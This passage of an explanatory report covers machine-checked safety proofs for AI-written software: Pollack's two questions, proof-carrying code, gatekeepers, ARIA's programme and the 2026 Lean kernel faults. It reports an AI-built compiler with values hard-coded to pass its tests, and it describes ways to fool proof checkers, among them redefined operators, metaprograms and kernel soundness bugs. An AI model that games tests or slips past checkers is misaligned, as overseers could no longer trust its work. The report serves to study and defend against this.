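# Machine-Checked Safety Proofs and the Human Audit of What They State

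## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and what does it leave to people?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in enough detail for a computer program to verify every step. Mathematicians use these proofs for theorems whose arguments are too long to check by hand, and engineers use them to show that software meets a stated requirement. For decades they took so much work that few projects could use them. AI systems now write long proofs quickly, which has revived interest in the old idea of having a program's author supply a proof that the program is safe, so that people can rely on the proof without having to trust the author. This report considers the case where the author is an AI system.

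A computer can establish that a machine-checked proof is valid, but somebody has to read the theorem and judge whether it is the one people needed. The computer cannot judge this because the need exists only in ordinary language and in people's heads.

### Formal proofs and kernels

The modern definition of a formal proof goes back about a century to the mathematician David Hilbert. As Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates it, a proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in a formal language. Each entry Aᵢ is either an axiom, meaning a sentence accepted without proof, or it follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. A toy example with two axioms:

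1. The valve is shut. (axiom)
2. If the valve is shut, no drug flows. (axiom)
3. No drug flows. (from 1 and 2)

A program can confirm line 3 by matching its symbols against earlier lines in the list. It needs no information about valves, and it would confirm line 3 even if the real valve were open.

Proofs of interesting theorems in this form are far too long to write out, so people use a proof assistant, software for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. The user, or an AI system, writes a script of instructions, many of which call search procedures, and the proof assistant expands the script into a full derivation. Even large, buggy search procedures do no harm, because the derivation must then pass the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as a small trusted component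 that must check every proof before anyone considers it good. Designers deliberately keep kernels short. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines, few enough for people to check by hand, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.

The de Bruijn criterion is a design rule requiring that a small program, called the kernel, be able to check the proofs a system produces. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the early proof checker Automath in 1967. The kernel checks only the derivation, so it accepts a valid proof even from a dishonest author and rejects a proof with a wrong step no matter who wrote it.

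Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks this is why language models suit the work. Finding a proof is hard but checking a candidate is easy, so a model can keep proposing candidates, and its mistakes waste time and money at worst, as long as the checker works correctly. That condition matters, because researchers found several faults in kernels in 2026. Careful users also run independent checkers, which are separately written programs that check the same exported proof.

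Trusting a checker instead of reading the proofs is worthwhile only if the checker is much smaller than the proofs. The computer scientist Robert Pollack passes on a remark about NQTHM, an early theorem prover, by J Moore, one of its creators. Moore said that, up to a certain date, a sceptic would have done better to read all the proofs NQTHM had checked than to read NQTHM itself, because the program was longer. Current proofs are far too long for that. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days, more than anyone is going to read.

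### Statement, definitions, implementation and proof

In everyday speech "theorem" covers both a claim and the argument for it. Proof assistants keep the two apart, and a good illustration comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A careless author might write it in Lean like this:

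∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement without warning because it is well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

The slip here is in the symbol ℕ, which is defined outside the statement itself. Even a one-line statement can depend on many definitions. For common notions, Lean users draw on Mathlib, a human-reviewed library that by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Where Mathlib has no suitable definition, somebody must write one. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. A recent formal version needs more than 10,000 lines of code on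 top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture, without proving anything about it. Anyone judging a theorem statement therefore has to judge every definition it uses.

Theorems about software have a further part, the implementation, which is the program, controller or design that somebody wants to rely on. The core of the statement is then a specification, a formal description of what the system must or must not do, and the theorem is that the implementation meets it. The proof is usually the longest part. CompCert, for example, is a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) formally proved to translate correctly. Donaldson reports that of its 42,000 lines in Rocq, about 6,000 are the compiler and about 4,000 define what programs mean in the languages involved. The other 32,000 are proof. Someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof, or the compiler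 code, since the theorem is about exactly that code. They still have to read some of the definitions, because those determine what "correct translation" means.

### Pollack's two questions

The standard account of how to divide this work comes from Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997). Pollack imagines receiving computer files that the sender describes as a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Before believing the theorem on the basis of these files, the recipient has to answer two questions.

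The question "Is it a theorem?" is whether the files contain a derivation that follows the rules of the stated logic. A machine can check this because both the derivation and the rules are formal. Pollack advises ignoring the tool that produced the proof and running a simple checker that does no searching and only confirms that each step follows by a rule. A sceptical recipient can read the checker's code, or use several checkers that other experts have examined.

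The question "What theorem is it?" is about whether the formula at the end of the derivation means what the sender claims. No machine can settle this, because one side of the comparison is an informal idea, so the recipient must read and understand the formula. According to Pollack, this requires reading any outstanding assumptions, the formal statement, and the definitions used in it, then the definitions used in those, and so on until none remain. All the other lemmas and definitions in the files can go unread, however many there are. This kind of examination is a statement audit, and a formal statement is faithful to the informal claim if it agrees with it.

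Even the human reader depends on software to some extent. The files are too big to search by eye for hidden assumptions, so the reader needs a tool that lists them. Pollack points out that the checker works on a structure in the computer's memory, while the reader sees a line of text. If the program that prints the text is misleading, the reader may approve one formula while the checker verifies another.

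Pollack thought the question "What theorem is it?" was no harder to answer for a machine-checked proof than for an ordinary journal proof, where the reader must also understand what the author is claiming. That seems right for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose formal statement is hardly longer than the informal one. It is less obviously right for a statement that depends on 10,000 lines of new definitions, or for a specification of a complicated machine that nobody had described precisely before.

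*Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, now distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and says that Lean can settle only the first question. It also groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with malicious proofs, which are designed to mislead the user. In effect, it advises using the strictest checks whenever a machine wrote the proof. This advice is a precaution and doesn't imply anything about the motives of AI systems.

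Some people doubt that a machine's verdict can justify belief in a proof at all. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process of scrutiny, and that a machine-checked proof leaves them only blind faith or disbelief. Pollack replied that the social process can work on checkers, since many people can read a small checker, rerun it and compare results. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, is closer to the older critics in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, and would claim to know a result only after studying it personally. Pollack partly agrees, conceding that belief in a machine-checked proof depends on the computer behaving as physics predicts, which no reader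 can confirm by thought alone.

The objection is valid for a person who wants to understand why a theorem is true. But the buyer of a safety-critical device wants good grounds for thinking that the stated property holds. The buyer can repeat the check on other hardware with a checker written by someone else, which ordinary appeals to authority don't allow.

### An invented example: the drug pump

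Suppose that a hospital wants a pump that gives a patient a strong painkiller on demand. (The example is invented.) An AI system writes the controller, which is the program that runs the pump's motor, and supplies a formal proof of this theorem:

*The pump delivers no more than 10 mg of the drug in any 60-minute period.*

To put this in symbols, call the controller C. A run of C is one possible history of the pump from the day it first starts, with button presses, changes of settings, power cuts and restarts in any order and at any time. Runs(C) is the set of all such histories. For a run r, let D(r, t) be the total amount of drug in milligrams that has left the pump by minute t. The time t can be any real number from 0 upwards, so a 60-minute period may begin at any instant and need not match the hours on a clock. The theorem is then

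∀ r ∈ Runs(C), ∀ t ≥ 0: D(r, t + 60) − D(r, t) ≤ 10

In words, the total rises by at most 10 mg in any 60-minute period, whatever happens to the pump.

The definition of Runs(C) also contains a world model, a mathematical description of the controller's environment. In this model, the motor moves in single steps, each step releases exactly 0.1 mg, and the drug leaves the pump in no other way. The clock is accurate, and the controller's log of past steps survives a power cut.

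A simple controller can meet the specification. It records the time of every motor step. Before allowing a new step, it counts the steps in the preceding 60 minutes, and if there are already 100, it blocks the new one. The proof applies to any 60-minute period. If the motor made no step in the period, the dose was zero. Otherwise, when the controller allowed the last step in the period, it had counted at most 99 steps in the preceding 60 minutes, including every earlier step in the period. So the period contains at most 100 steps, which deliver at most 10 mg.

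The kernel checks this argument, expanded from a paragraph into perhaps thousands of small inferences about the controller's code. Nobody at the hospital has to follow it, and nobody has to read the code either if the C in the theorem is the program on the pump, which a computer can check by comparing the two files. Someone who reads the formal language does have to check that the formula and the definitions of Runs and D correctly express "any 60-minute period", because the translation can easily be wrong while the proof is still valid. An engineer has to measure whether a motor step releases 0.1 mg. Whether 10 mg an hour is a safe limit for this drug and these patients is a medical judgement, and the proof has no bearing on it.

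Pollack recognized that neither of his questions covers these last matters. He wrote that a specification refers to some model of the physical world, and that "we can never completely model the world".

### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists built a working version of this arrangement in the 1990s, with human programmers in place of the AI system. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system to run small programs from untrusted sources inside its kernel, the protected core where a bad memory access can damage everything else on the machine. (This kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) They tested this on packet filters, short routines that decide which incoming network messages an application should receive. Operating systems usually interpreted each filter step by step with constant safety checks, which made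 filters about ten times slower.

Under proof-carrying code, the designer of the operating system first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a rule for computing a logical formula from any submitted program, the axioms that proofs may use, and a precondition that describes the state of the machine when the program starts. If the formula is true, the program behaves safely. The producer writes a program, proves its formula, and sends the program and the proof together. The operating system then computes the formula itself from the program it received and checks that the proof proves that formula.

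One of their examples is small enough to give here. The operating system keeps a table in which each user has two adjacent words of memory, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, and may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. If r is the address of the tag, the data word sits at r + 8, and the precondition is, leaving out a detail about word size,

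readable(r) ∧ readable(r + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r + 8))

The sample program adds 1 to the data word when the tag is not zero. Its formula states that whenever the precondition holds, every address the program reads is readable and, if the tag is not zero, the address it writes to is writable. Necula and Lee deliberately made the code awkward by reusing registers and doing work ahead of time, but the formula was still proved automatically. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

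The operating system recomputes the formula, so the producer cannot choose which theorem to prove. If somebody alters the program in transit, its formula will almost certainly change and the old proof will no longer match it. An altered proof will either be invalid or prove something else. If an attacker changes both and the check still succeeds, the new program also obeys the policy, so no harm follows. Necula and Lee point out that a digital signature gives no such protection, because it shows only where a program came from, and a producer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

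Their checker took about five pages of C code. It validated four packet filters, of 8 to 47 instructions, in roughly 1 to 2.5 milliseconds each, and the filters then ran at full speed. Producing the proofs was harder, because programs with loops needed extra annotations that the researchers had to write by hand. They named automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. AI systems have now largely removed that obstacle.

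The guarantee, however, covers only the policy. For packet filters, the policy concerned memory and termination, so a filter that selected all the wrong messages would have passed. The policy also described a simplified processor, without caches, timing or interrupts. Necula and Lee left out this detail to keep the policy readable, arguing that a complete description would be very complex and probably hard to trust.

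Lean now has a tool called comparator that works on the same principle. The party that wants the proof writes a file with the theorem statement and leaves the proof blank. An AI system submits its solution, and comparator checks that the solution's statement matches the original exactly, including every definition it depends on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. According to the Lean Language Reference, this still assumes that people made no errors in the original statement. If the hospital writes its own pump theorem this way, the following parties do the checks.

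| Part | In the pump example | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof steps | The argument from the controller's code to the 10 mg limit | The kernel and independent checkers |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard axioms, plus any that the AI system added | A tool lists them; a person decides which to accept |
| Statement | The formula with "for all r" and "for all t" | A person who can read the formal language and knows what the hospital wants |
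| Definitions | Runs, D, the units of time and dose | The same person; a tool can confirm that nobody has changed them since |
| Fit to the world | 0.1 mg per motor step, an accurate clock, 10 mg as the right limit | Engineers by measurement, clinicians by medical judgement |

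## Why ask AI systems for proofs of safety?

Necula and Lee wanted an operating system to run small programs without trusting the senders. Several AI researchers want the same protection against AI systems. They worry that people will soon be unable to check an AI system's work by reading it, because there is too much of it or because a very capable system could hide a flaw where no reviewer would look. If the system has to supply a proof, its motives matter less, because the kernel checks only the derivation.

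### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, made the most ambitious version of this case. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, and they propose that people deploy it only in the form of proof-carrying code. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

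1. Nobody can validly prove a false theorem, however intelligent they are.
2. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check.
3. AI systems will soon be able to find proofs of safety for useful programs.
4. People, with help from AI, can write specifications that capture what safety requires.
5. Hardware can enforce the rule by refusing to run any program without a valid proof.
6. Therefore people can rely on programs from an AI system they do not trust, and need to understand only the specification and the checker.

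A clever system might fool an examiner, or behave well only while people are testing it, but it cannot derive a falsehood by valid steps from true axioms. This distinguishes proof from other evidence of safety. However, a real checker is a program that may have bugs, so it could accept an invalid proof.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one because there are so many possible proofs. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. Checking one string is quick by comparison. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for MetaMath, another formal proof system, that has 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. They also explain that a good plan can greatly shorten the search. If a proof of length 2n splits into two halves that a system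 can look for separately, the search covers 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ strings instead of 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about 2 million strings instead of about 1.1 trillion. Real provers don't try strings blindly, but the arithmetic shows why it helps to break a problem into smaller goals, which Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at.

Their forecast about AI's ability to find proofs was bold in 2023. They could point to a system from Meta that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in MetaMath, but they admitted that no AI could yet verify programs on the scale they had in mind. The forecast has held up very well in mathematics. In 2026 AI generated the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI to produce a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified as correct in November. Progress with software has been slower.

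The paper offers the least support for its step about specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing these, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing, and they regard writing the code and proving it correct as the really hard parts. They call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But whoever writes that specification would have to decide whether a thief who removes the disk and reads it elsewhere has gained access to the computer, and whether a stolen password is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro put off harder requirements, such as not driving humanity extinct, and suggest starting with well-specified problems in computer security.

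Enforcement by hardware would require cooperation among manufacturers as well as engineering. Tegmark and Omohundro want worldwide industry standards under which powerful chips run only code that carries a proof, with the strictest rules for nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. If even one manufacturer ignored the standards, people could use its chips to run code without a proof.

They also argue that proof is the only reliable route to safety, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This reasoning is sound, because one could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either prove the property or contain a violation.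 But a memory of 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a system could be safe and have no proof short enough for anyone to find. A failed search for a proof therefore does not show that a system is dangerous, although it is a reason for caution where a capable attacker is looking for flaws.

The next section covers how reliable the checker is. Later sections cover whether people can audit a specification more easily than code, how a valid proof can establish the wrong theorem, and what can go wrong in the physical world even when the theorem is right.

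### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) puts this proposal and several related ones into a common framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They object to current safety practice because testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none is left. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safety measures within a day.

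In their framework, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on the following components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

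For the drug pump, the world model is the set of assumptions about the motor, the clock and the log. The specification is the limit of 10 mg in any 60 minutes, and the verifier is the proof assistant.

The guarantee need not be absolute. Write W for the world model, S for the specification and ε for a small number. The verifier may then establish that

P(the system violates S, according to W) ≤ ε

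An ordinary safety proof is the case where ε = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some weaker guarantees, such as a risk estimate that approaches the true value as the computer runs longer.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through simulators whose workings nobody understands, to causal models that human experts have fully audited and models derived from the laws of physics. A specification written as a sentence in ordinary English and interpreted by a black-box AI ranks near the bottom. Formal specifications that AI has assembled from parts audited by people rank higher, and a complete account of everything people might want, which nobody knows how to write, ranks at the top. Verifiers range from improvised tests to formal proofs. The best proof would be short enough for people to read, but they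 consider one that only a machine can check good enough. They add in a footnote that people need to understand only the verifier's simple code, not the system or the proof.

On its own, the footnote understates the human share of the work. Experts can examine the verifier's code once and then use it for every proof, but the world model and the specification are different for each application, so people have to judge both each time. Part of that judgement isn't technical, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

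Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the pump's world model had a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, a figure invented for illustration, the bound for a year of 8,760 hours would be about 92%, even though the proof had no gaps. Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for such guarantees to be worth much. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

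*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) drops most of this apparatus but keeps the division of labour. It grew out of a conversation in a research lab about AI assistants that produce text faster than anyone can read it. Colleagues had noticed students who were sure they had found something but could not explain why. Miranda's remedy is to have the machine check the answer while people check the question, much as Pollack proposed in 1997. Miranda presents this as a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

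Miranda concedes that checking the translation is "not trivial" and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. The original worry also remains, because a person can skim a formal statement as carelessly as anything else, though there is less to read.

Like Pollack, Miranda uses the favourable example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose meaning mathematicians had settled long before anyone wrote it in Lean. Miranda then goes much further, suggesting that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be described formally. The post contains no example of such a description, and safety engineering doesn't depend on the claim being true.

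### What could be proved safe

Ordinary software is the simplest case. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from the older language C into Rust, a language designed to prevent common memory errors. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model is small, consisting of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

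Controllers for physical machines need more. For a self-driving car, the same authors suggest a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others, and a world model that covers other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. Monitors in the car would check while driving whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup system with a smaller set of core safety rules would take over. Proofs could also cover hardware, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time.

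The examples become much vaguer as the tasks become more general. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and for a medical system, it is a precise diagnosis relative to a model of the human body. These goals are stated in English, and most of the work of turning them into formulas remains. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

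A more basic objection is that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a large AI model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a model with only a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but Hatfield-Dodds points out that the conclusions may not apply to the model that actually runs, because computers round numbers at every step.

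Omohundro accepts this for the large language models now in use, though researchers have proved some properties of simpler networks. He replies that the proof should be about a gatekeeper, a much simpler program that stands between the model and the world. The model can run any computation, but to act, it must submit the proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails.

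The drug pump shows why this can work. Suppose the hospital lets a language model decide when the pump should give a dose. The theorem about the pump still applies, because it covers button presses in any order and at any time, and a request from the model counts as another button press. The controller acts as the gatekeeper, so nobody has to prove anything about the model's weights. It is simpler than Omohundro's gatekeeper because it can decide by counting motor steps and needs no new proof for each dose. But the theorem doesn't rule out the model withholding the drug from a patient in severe pain, or requesting the full 10 mg every hour for a patient who needs none.

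So a gatekeeper answers the objection about weights wherever people can write a formal rule that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. How hard that is depends on the rule, as a dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design should not synthesize anything unless it was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds took this literally and replied that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro then explained that they meant a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a body such as a biosafety board, and a machine that provably makes nothing else. Engineers can specify that today, but the board must still decide, without a proof, which sequences are safe enough to list.

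Tegmark and Omohundro proposed another way to avoid dealing with the weights, which was to replace the network altogether. Other AI tools would work out which algorithm a trained network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a prover could handle. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that neural networks succeed because they are easy to train and have no special advantage in running the finished algorithm, so the rewritten code might be just as fast. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and expects people to keep using networks for those. If that is right, gatekeepers are the more practical option.

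### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently the main obstacle to safety proofs was labour. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, cites seL4, an operating system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Few organisations could devote that much labour to verification.

An experiment with a program called zlib shows how much has changed. Zlib compresses data, and countless other programs rely on it. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude convert it to Lean with very little human guidance. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in its success.) Claude wrote a readable version of the program, which passed the existing tests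 for zlib. It then stated and proved several theorems about the program, and work began on a faster version with a proof that it behaves the same way. The main theorem is, in ordinary notation,

∀ data, ∀ level: size(data) < 2³⁰ ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

If the data is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte), compressing it at any level and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original.

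The size limit is easy to overlook. Ammann's summary, that decompression "always returns exactly the original data", omits it. De Moura explains that the limit comes from Claude's proof and not from compression itself. The proof needed some bound on the number of steps, and Claude chose one large enough to make it work. The AI system therefore wrote part of the theorem statement to suit its own proof. The limit does no harm here as long as users know about it. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, which every user of zlib wants. A pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The existing tests guard against that sort of failure.

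Ammann cites broader evidence from a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. For each one, standard AI models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it measured only the part of the work that proof checkers can verify.

The labour needed to formalise mathematics has seen a similar fall. De Moura reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent took three weeks to formalise the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out as they get larger. The formalisation had 25,000 lines. An earlier one had taken dozens of people more than a year.

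Code without proofs has become cheaper still. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for less than $20,000. It can compile the Linux operating system, but it comes with no proof. De Moura says it contains values hard-coded only to pass its tests. In February 2026 he thought AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct. So far, proofs have become cheap for self-contained programs with a clear written standard, like zlib, sooner than for large systems.

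### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework described above. The original plan centred on a gatekeeper. Mathematicians would develop languages for world models and specifications, a new non-profit would receive £18 million to train AI that could use them, and other teams would apply the results to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

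ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan, partly because AI improved faster than it had expected. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership said that a special team to develop the machine learning now seemed much less valuable, because ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled that part and moved the £18 million into tools. It also dropped the next round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

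The change came partly because AI has become better at finding proofs than ARIA planned for, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast. Another reason counts against their hope for common rules. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make important systems harder to attack, which individual owners can do without waiting for a treaty.

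The new focus has a precedent. Between 2012 and 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA funded formally verified flight software, including software for a helicopter that carries people, and expert attackers failed to break into it. ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make such work routine. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test the results of each. A further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline at the end of October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

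The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA is still building and testing its open-source toolkit, which should let large numbers of AI agents produce verified programs and designs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list has 22 theory projects on the mathematics behind the toolkit, several of which have ended. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now developing products with industrial partners. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so the cybersecurity teams have about a year to show that they can verify software that people use.

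As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme's money goes to tools that help people audit both, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann's letter to potential applicants also suggested verifying proof checkers themselves, since a fault in a checker matters more once AI systems produce proofs in large numbers.

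## How far can the mechanical check be trusted?

In the summer of 2026, AI systems became good at finding faults in proof checkers, and people used them to make Lean accept "proofs" of false statements. Lean's developers repaired the faults and added stronger checks. By autumn, "checked in Lean" could mean anything from a single successful compilation to verification by five separate kernels.

The difference matters for work that is already public. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, such code can be an important signal that a theorem is correct, but if an AI system generated the code, somebody has to run tests first. As of mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

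### The steps of the check

Suppose the hospital from the pump example receives a Lean project containing the controller, the definitions and the proof. It begins by compiling the project, which includes a first check by the kernel and so normally rules out ill-formed statements and wrong proof steps. But a project still compiles, with a warning, if it uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

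Compilation also runs code that the author wrote. Lean lets users extend the language from within, which is called metaprogramming. Mathematicians use it to add their own notation, but the LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* explains that an author can also use it to change what the word "theorem" does or to write files to the reader's disk. The hospital should therefore compile the project in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer.

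Next, the hospital asks Lean to list every axiom that the theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference treats three as standard, covering when two statements count as equal, how to choose an element from a non-empty collection, and how to treat related objects as the same. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof is incomplete. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that part of the proof relies on compiled code. Any other entry is an axiom that somebody added. If the AI system had assumed that the pump never exceeds its limit, that assumption would appear in the list.

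A clean axiom list still doesn't show that the theorem is the right one. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The statement is true under that definition, so the kernel is correct to accept it. The file compiles, the axiom list is clean, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

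Comparator, the tool described earlier, catches this trick, because the plus sign has its usual meaning in the hospital's own copy of the statement.

Comparator has the sandboxed project exported to a plain file that lists definitions, statements and proofs. It never loads the author's compiled files into the program that does the comparing. The exported file contains no code that could run on the hospital's machine, so the author's code cannot tamper with a kernel that reads the file later.

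Finally, the kernel checks the exported file in a fresh process, and independent checkers can check it too. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* lists nanoda as optional, but recent events suggest that anyone who receives proofs from an untrusted author should turn it on. Since October, Lean has had a single command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it runs four more kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

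In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried these steps on seven tiny files. All seven compiled, although five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one appeared to prove that 1 is prime. The axiom list exposed two of these six files, and rechecking the proof exposed a third. The other three passed every kernel, including nanoda, and Sonny could catch them only by reading the statements and definitions.

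### The kernel faults of 2026

A soundness fault is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Researchers who suspect a fault therefore try to prove `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can have no proof.

The best-known case involves the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no placeholder and passed the kernel.

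De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel was missing a check in its handling of one complicated kind of definition. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because an earlier stage of Lean performs that check, but a metaprogram can bypass that stage. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

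Kumar's disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda. That version performed the check that the official kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated fault, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. The disproof exploited both the missing check and nanoda's fault. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the fault also affected comparator, and people who check possibly malicious proofs should update nanoda along with Lean.

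According to the LessWrong post, the disproof was a cheeky part of launching a company that uses Candle, a rival proof checker that Kumar helped write and that has its own proof of correctness. Kumar was not trying to pass off a false result, and anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could find the cheat.

Researchers found other faults in Lean before and after this one. The table draws on de Moura's account and Lean's release notes for versions 4.32.1 and 4.34.0 (both 2026).

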